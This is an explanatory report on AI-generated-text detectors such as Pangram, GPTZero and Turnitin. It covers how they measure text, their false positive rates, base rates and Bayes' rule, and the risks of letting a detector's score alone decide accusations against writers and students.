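# The risks of treating AI detectors as judges of what is real

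## What AI detectors do and what it means to treat one as an arbiter

An AI detector is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. It takes in a text, image, video or recording and outputs a score for how likely AI is to have made it. Teachers run detectors on essays, editors on manuscripts, and journalists on photographs and clips whose origin they doubt.

In October 2026 the US magazine The Atlantic reported that a detector called Pangram had classed "The Blue Fighter", a short story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, as entirely AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. The story had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reported in November that the prize had cleared him after interviewing him and analyzing his drafts.

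The accusation was about how a particular man had produced the story, but Pangram had assessed only its words. Inferring how he produced it from Pangram's output requires some knowledge of what the software measures.

### What text detectors measure

A user pastes a passage or uploads a file into a text detector, which returns an overall result, often with a line-by-line breakdown, according to the University of Kentucky's guidance for instructors.

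Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a detector can run a finished text through one and record how probable it rated each word that actually came next. These probabilities are usually summarized as perplexity, the geometric mean of their inverses. Perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, and 100 if it gave every word a one-in-a-hundred chance. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, explains that low perplexity is evidence of AI where AI prose tends to be more predictable than the human writing it is compared with. But people also write predictable prose, particularly in a second language or in technical fields with set phrases, so low perplexity can have causes other than AI.

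GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial tools, describes it this way.

Developers train other detectors on texts labeled as human or AI, adjusting a neural network until its output separates the two groups. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes this process. The company gathered writing that it believed to be human, divided each text into a prompt and a response, and had a range of language models respond to the same prompts. It then trained the classifier on pairs of human and AI text about the same topic, so subject matter alone did little to distinguish them. Pangram and Originality.ai, another commercial tool, are also trained classifiers. Pangram's developers add "hard-negative mining",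 in which they find human texts that the current version wrongly flags and retrain on them.

A plagiarism checker finds matching passages, and the instructor can open the source and compare. An AI detector provides no source to check, and its result is an estimate however precise the number looks. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a passage is no substitute. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) points out that a chatbot can simply make up an answer.

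Detectors present their results differently. Pangram and GPTZero can label a document "Mixed" if it seems part human and part AI, while Originality.ai has no such label. Pangram also displays a percentage, which estimates how much of the text is AI-written. The tool shows its confidence separately, but the essayist Freddie deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people take "100% AI" to mean that the tool is 100% sure.

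### Images, video and voice

Forensic classifiers for other media also learn from labeled examples and return a score. An image detector analyzes pixel values and can pick up signs of generation, such as faint repeating patterns left when a network enlarges a small image, or the absence of the noise that a camera sensor adds. Video detectors often work frame by frame and add checks across time, such as whether the lips match the sound. Voice detectors commonly convert a recording into a spectrogram, which maps the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and search it for traces of speech synthesis. Some tools add a heat map or a timeline that marks the suspicious parts.

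That extra detail matters because a file can be partly synthetic. A genuine photograph may have one AI-edited corner, and genuine footage may include a cloned voice. A single score for the whole file doesn't show which parts are synthetic.

### Watermarks and provenance

All of these detectors work from traces that nobody left on purpose, whereas a watermark is added deliberately. The company that runs a text generator can make it slightly favor certain words according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can then test whether those words appear more often than chance would allow. An image generator can alter pixels in a pattern too faint to see. Google's SynthID is one such watermarking system.

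Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. Under the C2PA standard, which a coalition of technology and media companies maintains, a camera or editing program can attach this record to the file as cryptographically signed metadata. Later tampering invalidates the signature.

A valid watermark or signature is much more specific evidence than a detector's score because it ties the file to a particular system or signer. A missing one means little, since many generators add no watermark and a screenshot discards the metadata. Provenance can therefore protect people who have a record to show, but it doesn't help establish the origin of most unmarked material, which is what people use detectors to check.

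### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A false positive is human-made or authentic material that the detector labels AI-made. A false negative is AI-made material that it labels human-made or authentic. The table shows how many of each would occur in 1,000 human-written and 1,000 AI-written texts at the rates OpenAI published for its 2023 classifier.

| | Flagged as AI-made | Not flagged |
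|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 260 correct detections | 740 false negatives |
| 1,000 human-written texts | 90 false positives | 910 correctly passed |

The top row shows that the detector correctly flags 26% of AI-made material, which is its detection rate. The bottom row shows that it wrongly flags 9% of human-made material, which is its false positive rate (FPR). Each rate applies to material whose origin is already known.

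A detector gives each item a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but lets more AI text through. Schnell notes that moving the threshold only trades one error for the other as long as some human texts score as high as some AI texts. OpenAI had already set its threshold high, so its web tool marked a text as likely AI-written only when the classifier's confidence was very high.

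Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and that can't be determined by statistics. Weber-Wulff and colleagues call the false positive the worst case in academic settings, because it can lead to an honest student being accused. Turnitin, whose plagiarism and AI checks many universities use, told NPR (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. A newsroom about to broadcast a faked video of a politician would have reason to accept more false positives.

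Published error rates also depend on how testers count "Mixed" verdicts. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict on a wholly AI-written passage as a miss, and would have counted one on a human-written passage as a false positive. A tester who excluded these verdicts could report different rates for the same software.

### From OpenAI's classifier to the tools of 2026

AI detectors slightly predate the panic about ChatGPT. OpenAI had released a classifier before its 2023 one, and in 2022 researchers ran the GPT-2 Output Detector on 50 scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written. According to the summary in Weber-Wulff and colleagues, the detector gave 33 of them a high probability of being AI text and scored the other 17 below 50%.

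After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, AI detection went from a research problem to something schools wanted to buy. OpenAI released its new classifier on 31 January 2023. Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, said that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). In its announcement, OpenAI told users not to make the classifier a primary decision-making tool. It said the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, much worse outside English, and sometimes confidently wrong about human writing. No detector can tell whether a person or a machine wrote some texts, such as a list of the first thousand prime numbers, because the correct answer is always the same.

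The technology site The Decoder also reported the AUROC of OpenAI's classifier at launch. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.97 on its validation data and 0.66 on the "challenge set" that also produced the 26% and 9% figures. A buyer who saw only the validation score would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

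OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing "its low rate of accuracy". The company said it was researching provenance techniques for text.

Universities were already using detectors widely. In its report on the withdrawal, Times Higher Education noted that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. If nearly all of those essays were human work, each percentage point in the false positive rate would mean about 650,000 false flags. In independent tests that year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tried 14 tools, including Turnitin's, and judged them neither accurate nor reliable. The tools tended to classify text as human, so they missed a good deal of AI writing. Meanwhile, four companies each claimed to have the best detector on the market.

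That verdict is out of date for the strongest products. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023, and according to the Columbia Journalism Review it has since grown popular among writers, journalists and academics. In Epoch AI's tests, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 passages that well-known authors had published before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's 9% figure comes from a product that disappeared three years ago, so it is not a good reason to dismiss detectors in 2026.

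Better accuracy still doesn't settle whether a detector should decide anything alone, and it probably makes that question more pressing. Few people will rely on a plainly bad tool without checking it, but checking one that is usually right starts to seem like a waste of time.

### When a detector becomes an arbiter

An arbiter, in the sense used here, is a detector whose verdict decides the outcome, with no independent evidence needed to confirm it. Four marks identify the role:

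- The verdict triggers a consequence, such as a failing grade, a canceled contract or a public accusation.
- Nothing else has to confirm the verdict first.
- The accused person has to disprove it.
- Review of the decision is weak or absent.

Whether a detector is an arbiter depends on the procedure around the software, not on how accurate it is. Even a poor detector can be harmless if no one relies on its scores. Turnitin warns on its website that its AI score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", but the detector is still an arbiter when an instructor acts on the score alone.

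It can be hard to tell from outside whether anything besides the detector has confirmed its verdict. An editor who sees a score of 98%, rereads the manuscript and now finds the prose mechanical has not gained independent evidence, since the score prompted the impression. A second detector adds less than it seems to if it responds to the same features of the text. Evidence about how the work was produced is a different kind of evidence. Schnell separates three tasks that people often treat as one: judging whether a text resembles human or machine prose, working out what process produced it, and vouching that a given person wrote it under given conditions. A detector does the first. It has only the finished text and cannot question the writer or follow up on the answers.

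The Caine Prize based its decision about whether its winning story used AI on much more than the text. According to a statement on its *Press* page, the prize conducted a month-long review in which it interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also analyzed the metadata of the drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of AI use. This doesn't prove Pangram wrong, and the prize was examining its own winner.

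The Atlantic's part in the affair is harder to classify. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that the prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, heard about the allegation on a Friday and that the article appeared that Sunday. She wished the magazine had set "evidence of real human investigation" alongside Pangram's result. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the article, had quoted Wakatama in it and pointed to Pangram's internal research, which showed that its assessments were rarely wrong. Even if that is so, the consequence came before the inquiry that could have tested the verdict.

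Kundizeza could answer because he had kept his files. A writer who works in a single document and overwrites it has much less to show, and even ample records may not be enough. In November 2026 the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*, after her agent had reportedly dropped the book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reported that she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove her authorship. In a letter to colleagues, which the publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt reprinted, the agent acknowledged eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, but still concluded that there was "a significant question-mark over the novel". Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the book when two other detectors had not. The case remains unresolved. It illustrates how hard the third mark is to escape,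 because a skeptic can accept that drafts show someone worked on a text and still ask where the sentences came from.

A student at Adelphi University in New York lost his internal appeal and had to sue to clear his record, according to Rutgers' *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

The alternative is to use a detector only to choose which work deserves a closer look. The school district of Broward County, Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin in roughly this way. Sherri Wilson, its director of innovative learning, told NPR that the tool helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading", and that the district knows detectors make mistakes. A false positive then puts a student through an awkward conversation, and this may happen repeatedly to students whose style triggers the software. The University of Kentucky, which recommends against using detectors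 in assessment at all, warns of a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which some students' work gets close examination while other work, including AI text that the detector missed, gets none.

Screening can also turn into arbitration without a change in the written policy. If a student explains how she wrote the essay, no other evidence against her turns up, and she still loses the grade because of the flag, then the conversation was a formality and the school has treated the detector as an arbiter.

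## What a detector's score does and does not say

An instructor who pastes in an essay and gets back "98% AI" can read the number as the chance that AI wrote the essay, the share of the essay that AI wrote, or the chance that the student broke a rule. The software can't have computed the last, because it has no information about the course's rules. Even a correct finding that AI produced some of the words doesn't show whether the course allowed it, which Schnell treats as a separate inference. A student who runs her essay through a grammar tool that the course permits may get a high score, while a student who takes a forbidden outline from a chatbot and writes every sentence himself may get a low one.

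That leaves the chance and the share, and vendors differ on which of them they report.

### What vendors compute

Turnitin's percentage is the share of a submission's "qualifying text" that its model attributes to AI. According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the software cuts the submission into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, to capture each sentence in context, and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. Only long-form prose qualifies, as Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* explains, so the percentage may not describe the whole submission. A lab report that consists mostly of tables could in principle show 98% because the model attributes nearly all of its few paragraphs to AI. Like Pangram's percentage, the figure does not measure confidence, although Turnitin has found that false positives are more common at low percentages and marks scores under 20% with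 an asterisk.

When a detector scores sentences in context, a sentence's verdict can depend on its neighbors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials with Pangram in which identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. The paper also reports a test of Pangram 4.1 on a published 2024 article that openly attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages fell in segments that it labeled human with high confidence. One composite document can't establish an error rate, and the paper doesn't use it to estimate one. But the test does show that a segment's label is a guess, which a reader of Pangram's report could easily mistake for a record of who wrote the segment.

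The meaning of Pangram's score changed with version 3.0. Version 2 gave each segment a probability of being AI-generated, then produced an overall confidence and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The score now estimates how heavily AI intervened in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the text is AI-generated.

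The newspaper study also compared two vendors' labels on the same articles. GPTZero labeled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI. The labels differed on only 10 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human. Nobody knows how many of the 108 were AI-written, so the comparison doesn't show which tool was wrong.

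### From a flag to the chance that AI wrote the text

An instructor who has a flag wants to know how often flagged essays turn out to be AI-made. That is the detector's precision, which follows by Bayes' rule from the detection rate, the FPR and the base rate:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of checked essays that are AI-made. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-made, with a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 900 AI essays and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Precision is 900 out of 990, or 90.9%. If only 100 of the essays are AI-made, the same detector makes 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so more than half of the students it flags are innocent.

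| AI-made essays in 10,000 | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 90.0% |

The lower rows matter because Pangram advertises a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. If that figure holds for the essays in question, the familiar objection that most flags are false because cheating is rare applies only where AI use is very rare.

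A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the detector will flag about one of every 10,000 human texts. It is a mistake to read this rate as the chance that a flagged text is human, as Very Fine Print's *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by someone who runs a community for romance readers, does in its opening paragraph. That chance also depends on how many of the texts checked are AI-written, and in the last row of the table it is one in ten. If none of them are, every flag is false, however good the detector is.

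The blogger's own experiment came close to that extreme. To test whether Pangram had merely memorized old writing, the blogger bought 45 old books that had no digital edition, scanned them and submitted all 2.9 million words. Pangram labeled four of the 8,029 segments as AI. It was right, because all the flagged text consisted of tables that the AI-based scanning software had generated on blank pages. The post later uses the error rate correctly, estimating that an author as prolific as Stephen King, whose work comes to about 32,000 segments, should expect three false flags in a career.

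Bayes' rule is easier to apply to a single case in the form of odds. After a flag, the odds that an essay is AI-made are the odds before anyone ran the detector, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the FPR. With 90% detection, a flag multiplies the odds by 90 if the FPR is 1%, and by 9,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. In a class with one AI essay for every nine human ones, a flag from the detector with a 1% FPR therefore gives odds of ten to one, which is the 90.9% in the table.

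Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. Suppose the student produces drafts of a kind that an honest writer is ten times as likely to have as a cheat. The odds that she cheated fall from 10:1 to even. With the stronger detector, they fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1, and she still looks guilty. So the lower a detector's advertised FPR, the more important it is that the figure is right for this kind of writing and writer. If the true rate for a student's prose is a hundred times the advertised one, the odds against her are a hundred times too high.

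Even a score that a vendor has calibrated as a probability has a base rate built into it. Imagine a tool whose developers calibrated it on a collection that was half AI, so that texts scoring 98% really were AI-made 98% of the time. The evidence from the text itself then amounts to odds of 49 to one. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-made, the same text has an 84% chance of being AI. Where one in a hundred is, the chance is 33%. Schnell warns about this mismatch, which no amount of accuracy in the original calibration would fix. (Many scores are poorly calibrated to begin with.)

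The base rate in a real class is usually a guess. The blogger Andrew Wheeler points out that nobody can know the true share of AI writing in a collection unless someone assembled it artificially. But an institution can still estimate the maximum number of false flags, because it knows how many flags it received. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that just under a tenth of 38.5 million submissions came back as at least 20% AI. Turnitin's vice-president of AI says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company tests to keep false positives under 1%. If it met that target on those submissions, it wrongly flagged at most 385,000 of them, or roughly one in ten of those it flagged. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many students used AI, but it only works for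 an institution with many flags, such as a university with thousands, and not for an instructor with two.

### Forty essays by one student

A student may submit 40 essays over the course of a degree. If all 40 are honest, and a detector has a false positive rate of 1% with independent errors, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.4%, or about one student in 250.

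The errors are not independent, though. A false flag on one essay makes a false flag on the next more likely, because the same person writes both, often in the same genre. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) reports Pangram's own measurements, with an FPR of 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes, which is nearly 60 times as high. Pangram's model card for version 3.3 also lists technical manuals, templated writing and dense equations among the material more prone to false positives. A student whose coursework consists of such material faces a different rate from a student of literature.

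Suppose one student in ten writes in a style that the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of the time, and the detector wrongly flags everyone else's work 0.5% of the time. The average false positive rate is still 1%. Over 40 essays each, 90% of the first group get at least one false flag, compared with 18% of everyone else. Across all students, 25% get at least one, lower than the 33% expected if every essay had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, because the false flags cluster on the same people.

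A second flag on the same student is weaker evidence than it would be if the detector's errors were independent. In the example, a student who has already had one false flag has a 3.25% chance of another on her next essay, more than three times the average. If she is falsely flagged again, her record will look like repeated cheating, even though her writing style caused both flags.

### Human text that AI has edited

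Much of what people now write is part human and part AI, though the discussion so far has assumed that each essay is one or the other. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pangram and two universities, reports that about two-thirds of the writing requests in a study of over a million ChatGPT conversations asked the model to modify the user's own text. PAN 2025, a research competition, asked entrants to sort texts into six categories, listed in *Unibuc* (2026): wholly human, begun by a person and continued by a machine, written by a person and polished by a machine, machine-written and then disguised, machine-written and then edited by a person, and deeply mixed. A two-way detector has to label every one of these texts either human or AI.

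In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested 12 detectors on human writing polished by AI. They took 300 texts written before language models were widely used, including blog posts, emails and paper abstracts, and had five models polish them to 11 different degrees. After discarding versions whose meaning had drifted, they had about 14,700 samples. At the gentlest setting, "extremely minor" polishing, GPT-4o mostly added commas and capital letters to one diary-like blog post.

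Pangram flagged none of the 300 untouched originals, and GPTZero flagged 7.5% of them. After extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small open model, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%. Several detectors also failed to distinguish light editing from heavy editing. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, flagged 10.1% of texts in which GPT-4o was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% of those in which it was asked to change 75%.

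The figures for the commercial tools are probably somewhat high. The detectors flagged text edited by Llama-2-7B most often, at an average of 45% on the gentlest setting, compared with 25% to 32% for the other models. But Llama-2-7B also seems to have followed the editing instruction badly. Only 196 of its 300 "extremely minor" versions stayed close enough in meaning to the originals to be kept, compared with 297 for GPT-4o, so some of the 196 may contain more than minor changes. Saha and Feizi also set each detector's threshold to maximize its accuracy on unedited text. For Pangram, this meant counting any score above 0.01 as AI, so an ordinary user might well have seen fewer flags.

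The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Originality.ai correctly classified 92% of human-written articles as human. After Mistral or Gemma-3 polished the same articles, with instructions to change 10% of the text, it classified 12% of them as human.

Whether these flags are errors depends on what "AI" means. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between counting a lightly edited text as AI and counting it as human work with assistance, and warns against comparing the resulting rates as ordinary errors. Pangram's 43% in Saha and Feizi's test is a poor detection rate if such texts count as AI, but a terrible false positive rate if they count as human work.

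The best threshold for a detector depends on which uses of AI count as an offense. Thai and colleagues tuned an older version of Pangram for two jobs on the same collection of human, edited and AI-made texts. The best threshold was 0.001 for separating untouched human writing from anything AI had touched, and 0.998 for separating wholly AI-made text from everything else. No single threshold could have served both a teacher who forbids all AI and a teacher who allows proofreading.

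Their alternative, EditLens, is the model behind Pangram's current score. The researchers had three language models edit human texts under 303 different prompts. They measured how much each edit changed the text, mainly by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The scale ran from 0 for untouched text to 1 for wholly generated text. They then trained EditLens to predict that number from the edited version alone. The score therefore estimates how far a text is from an original that the software has never seen. An ideal model would output the average amount of change across all the originals that could have led to that text.

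EditLens works considerably better than a two-way label. It distinguished untouched human text from text involving any AI with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the older Pangram. It also sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-made with 90% accuracy. Its scores rose with the amount of polishing, while the older Pangram's scores clustered near 0 or 1 regardless of the amount.

In an example from Pangram's technical note on version 3.0, the company's staff had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in different ways. The version cleaned up for submission to a literary journal scored 0.52, which Pangram labeled "Lightly Edited". The version with more vibrant language scored 0.79 ("Moderately Edited"), and the rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 ("Fully AI"). That last label is fair in a sense, because ChatGPT had replaced the prose, but the argument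 about Ishiguro was still the original writer's. An instructor who took the label to mean that the student had contributed nothing would be wrong.

The labels also depend on cutoffs that people choose. For an open version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts every score above 0.63 as AI-generated. That would include a score of 0.79, which Pangram's product labeled "Moderately Edited". The two models are not identical, so their scales may not match, and a score means little without the name and version of the tool.

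The false positive rate also depends on which labels a school acts on. Pangram reports that it classifies 99.84% of human-written essays as fully human, 0.14% as lightly AI-assisted, 0.013% as moderately assisted and 0.0064% as fully AI-generated. A school using this detector would wrongly flag about 1 human essay in 16,000 if it acted only on the "fully AI-generated" label, but about 1 in 630 if it acted on any of the three AI labels.

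Even a graded score can be the same for very different uses of AI. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of AI editing as scope, the share of the text the AI changed, multiplied by intensity, how much it changed those parts. Heavily rewriting a fifth of an essay (0.2 × 0.8) and lightly editing four-fifths of it (0.8 × 0.2) both give 0.16. A teacher might consider the heavy rewriting serious and not mind the light editing.

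Reviewers at a machine learning conference looked up Pangram's scores for their own reviews. One had written in Chinese and translated with GPT, and found all five reviews labeled as AI-edited to some degree. Another had used a language model to smooth the English, and Pangram labeled the reviews fully human. Both results are plausible for a tool that measures how much AI changed the prose. But a conference that relied on these labels would wrongly flag the first reviewer if its rules permitted translation, and would miss the second if its rules forbade all AI use.

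### The total-variation bound and the reply to it

Better detectors can reduce the uncertainty only up to a limit, even for texts that are wholly human or wholly AI-made. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and showed that the limit depends on how much the two kinds of writing overlap.

A human writer and an AI each have some probability of producing any given text. Total variation (TV) is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute differences between these two probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities match for every text and 1 if no text could come from both sources. TV is also the most that the two sources can differ in their probability of producing a text from any given set. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by at most TV.

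AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold moves. If the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, or above 1, then the area under it has a ceiling:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A better algorithm or more training data cannot raise that limit. Sadasivan and colleagues then assume that TV will fall as language models get better at imitating people, which would make detection steadily harder.

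The theorem is sound, but the assumption is weaker. To support it, the paper reports that TV shrank with model size in toy networks trained on synthetic data and in estimates for the four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Those estimates sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups of words, which can hide differences between human and AI text but can't create them. The inequality also sets a lower limit on TV. If a detector really catches 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1%, TV is at least 0.89 for the material in the test. The strongest commercial tools reportedly do better than that on unedited AI text, so such text still differs greatly from human text.

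Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can still work when TV is small, because differences accumulate as the detector gets more text. If a phrase appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, its presence or absence in a single sentence gives a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC ceiling of about 0.6. Counting how often it appears in 100 independent sentences raises the TV to about 0.68 and the ceiling to about 0.95. They show that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, provided the two sources differ at all. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample.

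Their experiments support this. When a simple classifier received two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Ready-made detectors also did better on longer passages. Paraphrasing cut their performance by about 15%, but they still improved with length.

As Schnell observes, the two papers are compatible. One describes what happens as human and AI writing become more alike, and the other describes how much evidence is needed to detect any remaining difference, but neither establishes whether a person or an AI wrote a particular essay.

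Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account that may be a bot, whose posts an investigator can keep collecting, but an instructor can't collect more of the same essay. The essay's sentences also share a topic and an author, and the paper shows that detection requires more text when samples are dependent. The instructor could pool the student's other essays, but only by assuming that they all came from the same source, and a student may well have written 39 of them and generated the fortieth.

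Both results also concern averages over two populations of text. AUROC compares a random AI text with a random human one, but the accused student is a particular person, whose prose may be much closer to a model's output than most people's is. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their theorem also applies when the human source is one individual. For the student, the relevant TV is between her own writing and the AI's, and nobody has measured it. If she wrote the essay and had a chatbot polish it, the text came from neither source.

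A high probability isn't certainty. Bayes' rule returns exactly 100% only if no human could have written the essay, and Schnell calls it audacious to claim that of ordinary prose. He suggests that an instructor who needs to know more should get new evidence, for instance by asking the student where a quotation came from or how the argument would change under a different assumption.

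## How often text detectors accuse human writers

The chance that a student with a flagged essay used AI depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate, and published measurements of that rate range from 0% to 100%. These measurements come from different detectors, kinds of writing and years, and two of the best-known sets date from 2023.

### The tests of 2023

Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detection tools partly on human writing that had never been online. Nine researchers each contributed one document in English and one in another language, which DeepL or Google Translate translated into English. ChatGPT generated the other 36 documents, and the researchers disguised half of them by editing or paraphrasing.

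Every tool classified fewer than 80% of the 54 documents correctly, mostly because the tools missed AI text. The researchers counted any verdict that leaned toward AI as a false accusation if a person had written the document. The 126 checks of the English originals produced three false accusations (2.4%), all from GPTZero. The 126 checks of the translated documents produced 14 (11.1%). Eight tools made no false accusations, but one of them, Content at Scale, classified every document as human, including all 36 from ChatGPT.

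Each tool was tested on only 18 human-written documents, so a tool that wrongly flags 15% of human writing would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, reports a much higher false positive rate for people writing in a second language. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

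All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If they had erred independently at their average rate, this would have happened to about three essays at most. A teacher who accused only the writers flagged by all seven would still have accused a fifth of these writers. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so the detectors were probably responding to the same plain, predictable prose. Schnell reports that the average rate fell to 11.6% after an AI reworded the essays, and finds it ironic that real AI assistance made them look more human.

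Schnell also warns that these results may not hold for current systems. They are still good evidence that a detector can be nearly faultless on one group of writers and useless on another, a difference that a single average would hide.

### The best commercial tools

Jabarian and Imas (2025), two researchers at the University of Chicago, make the strongest case for current detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. For each passage, four AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote a counterpart of similar length and content. The researchers then ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on both the human and AI passages.

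With every detector's threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.11%, and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. Pangram also missed few of the AI passages, between 1.3% and 2.7% depending on which model wrote them.

Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold to the value that best separated human from AI text in each genre. The table shows the false positive rates at those thresholds, from the longest passages to the shortest.

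| Genre | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.13% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 1.00% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.00% | 2.18% | 0.75% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.38% | 1.70% | 0.50% |

Detectors wrongly flag human writing most often when the text is short. On passages under 50 words, of which the corpus had about 160, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. Even the best detector is therefore least reliable when a teacher pastes in a two-sentence answer.

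The thresholds behind the table make all three products look slightly more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose them using the same passages on which they then measured the errors. Most people would also use different settings. Pangram's threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.002, and a user who left it at 0.5 would have seen no false flags but missed more AI text.

### Setting the error rate first

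Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. The institution then takes a sample of writing it knows is human and adjusts each detector's threshold until the share of wrongly flagged texts is within the cap. Finally, it compares how much AI text each detector misses at that setting. This makes detectors comparable even though their scores are on different scales.

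Pangram was the only tool tested that could meet a false positive cap of 0.5%, or one false flag in 200 human texts, without losing accuracy. Under that cap, it missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of the AI passages. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model, and GPTZero missed all of them.

GPTZero is more useful than its result under the 0.5% cap suggests. It gave about 14 of the human passages scores above 0.9, so its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. The only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing. Under a 1% cap, it missed no more than 3% of the AI text from any model. A school could therefore find GPTZero worthless or rather good depending on which of these two caps it chose.

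A cap on the false positive rate also holds only for the kind of writing used to set it, and Jabarian and Imas's corpus contains no student essays. To be 95% confident that a detector met a 0.5% cap on lab reports, a university would need to test it on about 600 reports known to be human-written and get no false flags. For a cap of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such reports, again with no false flags.

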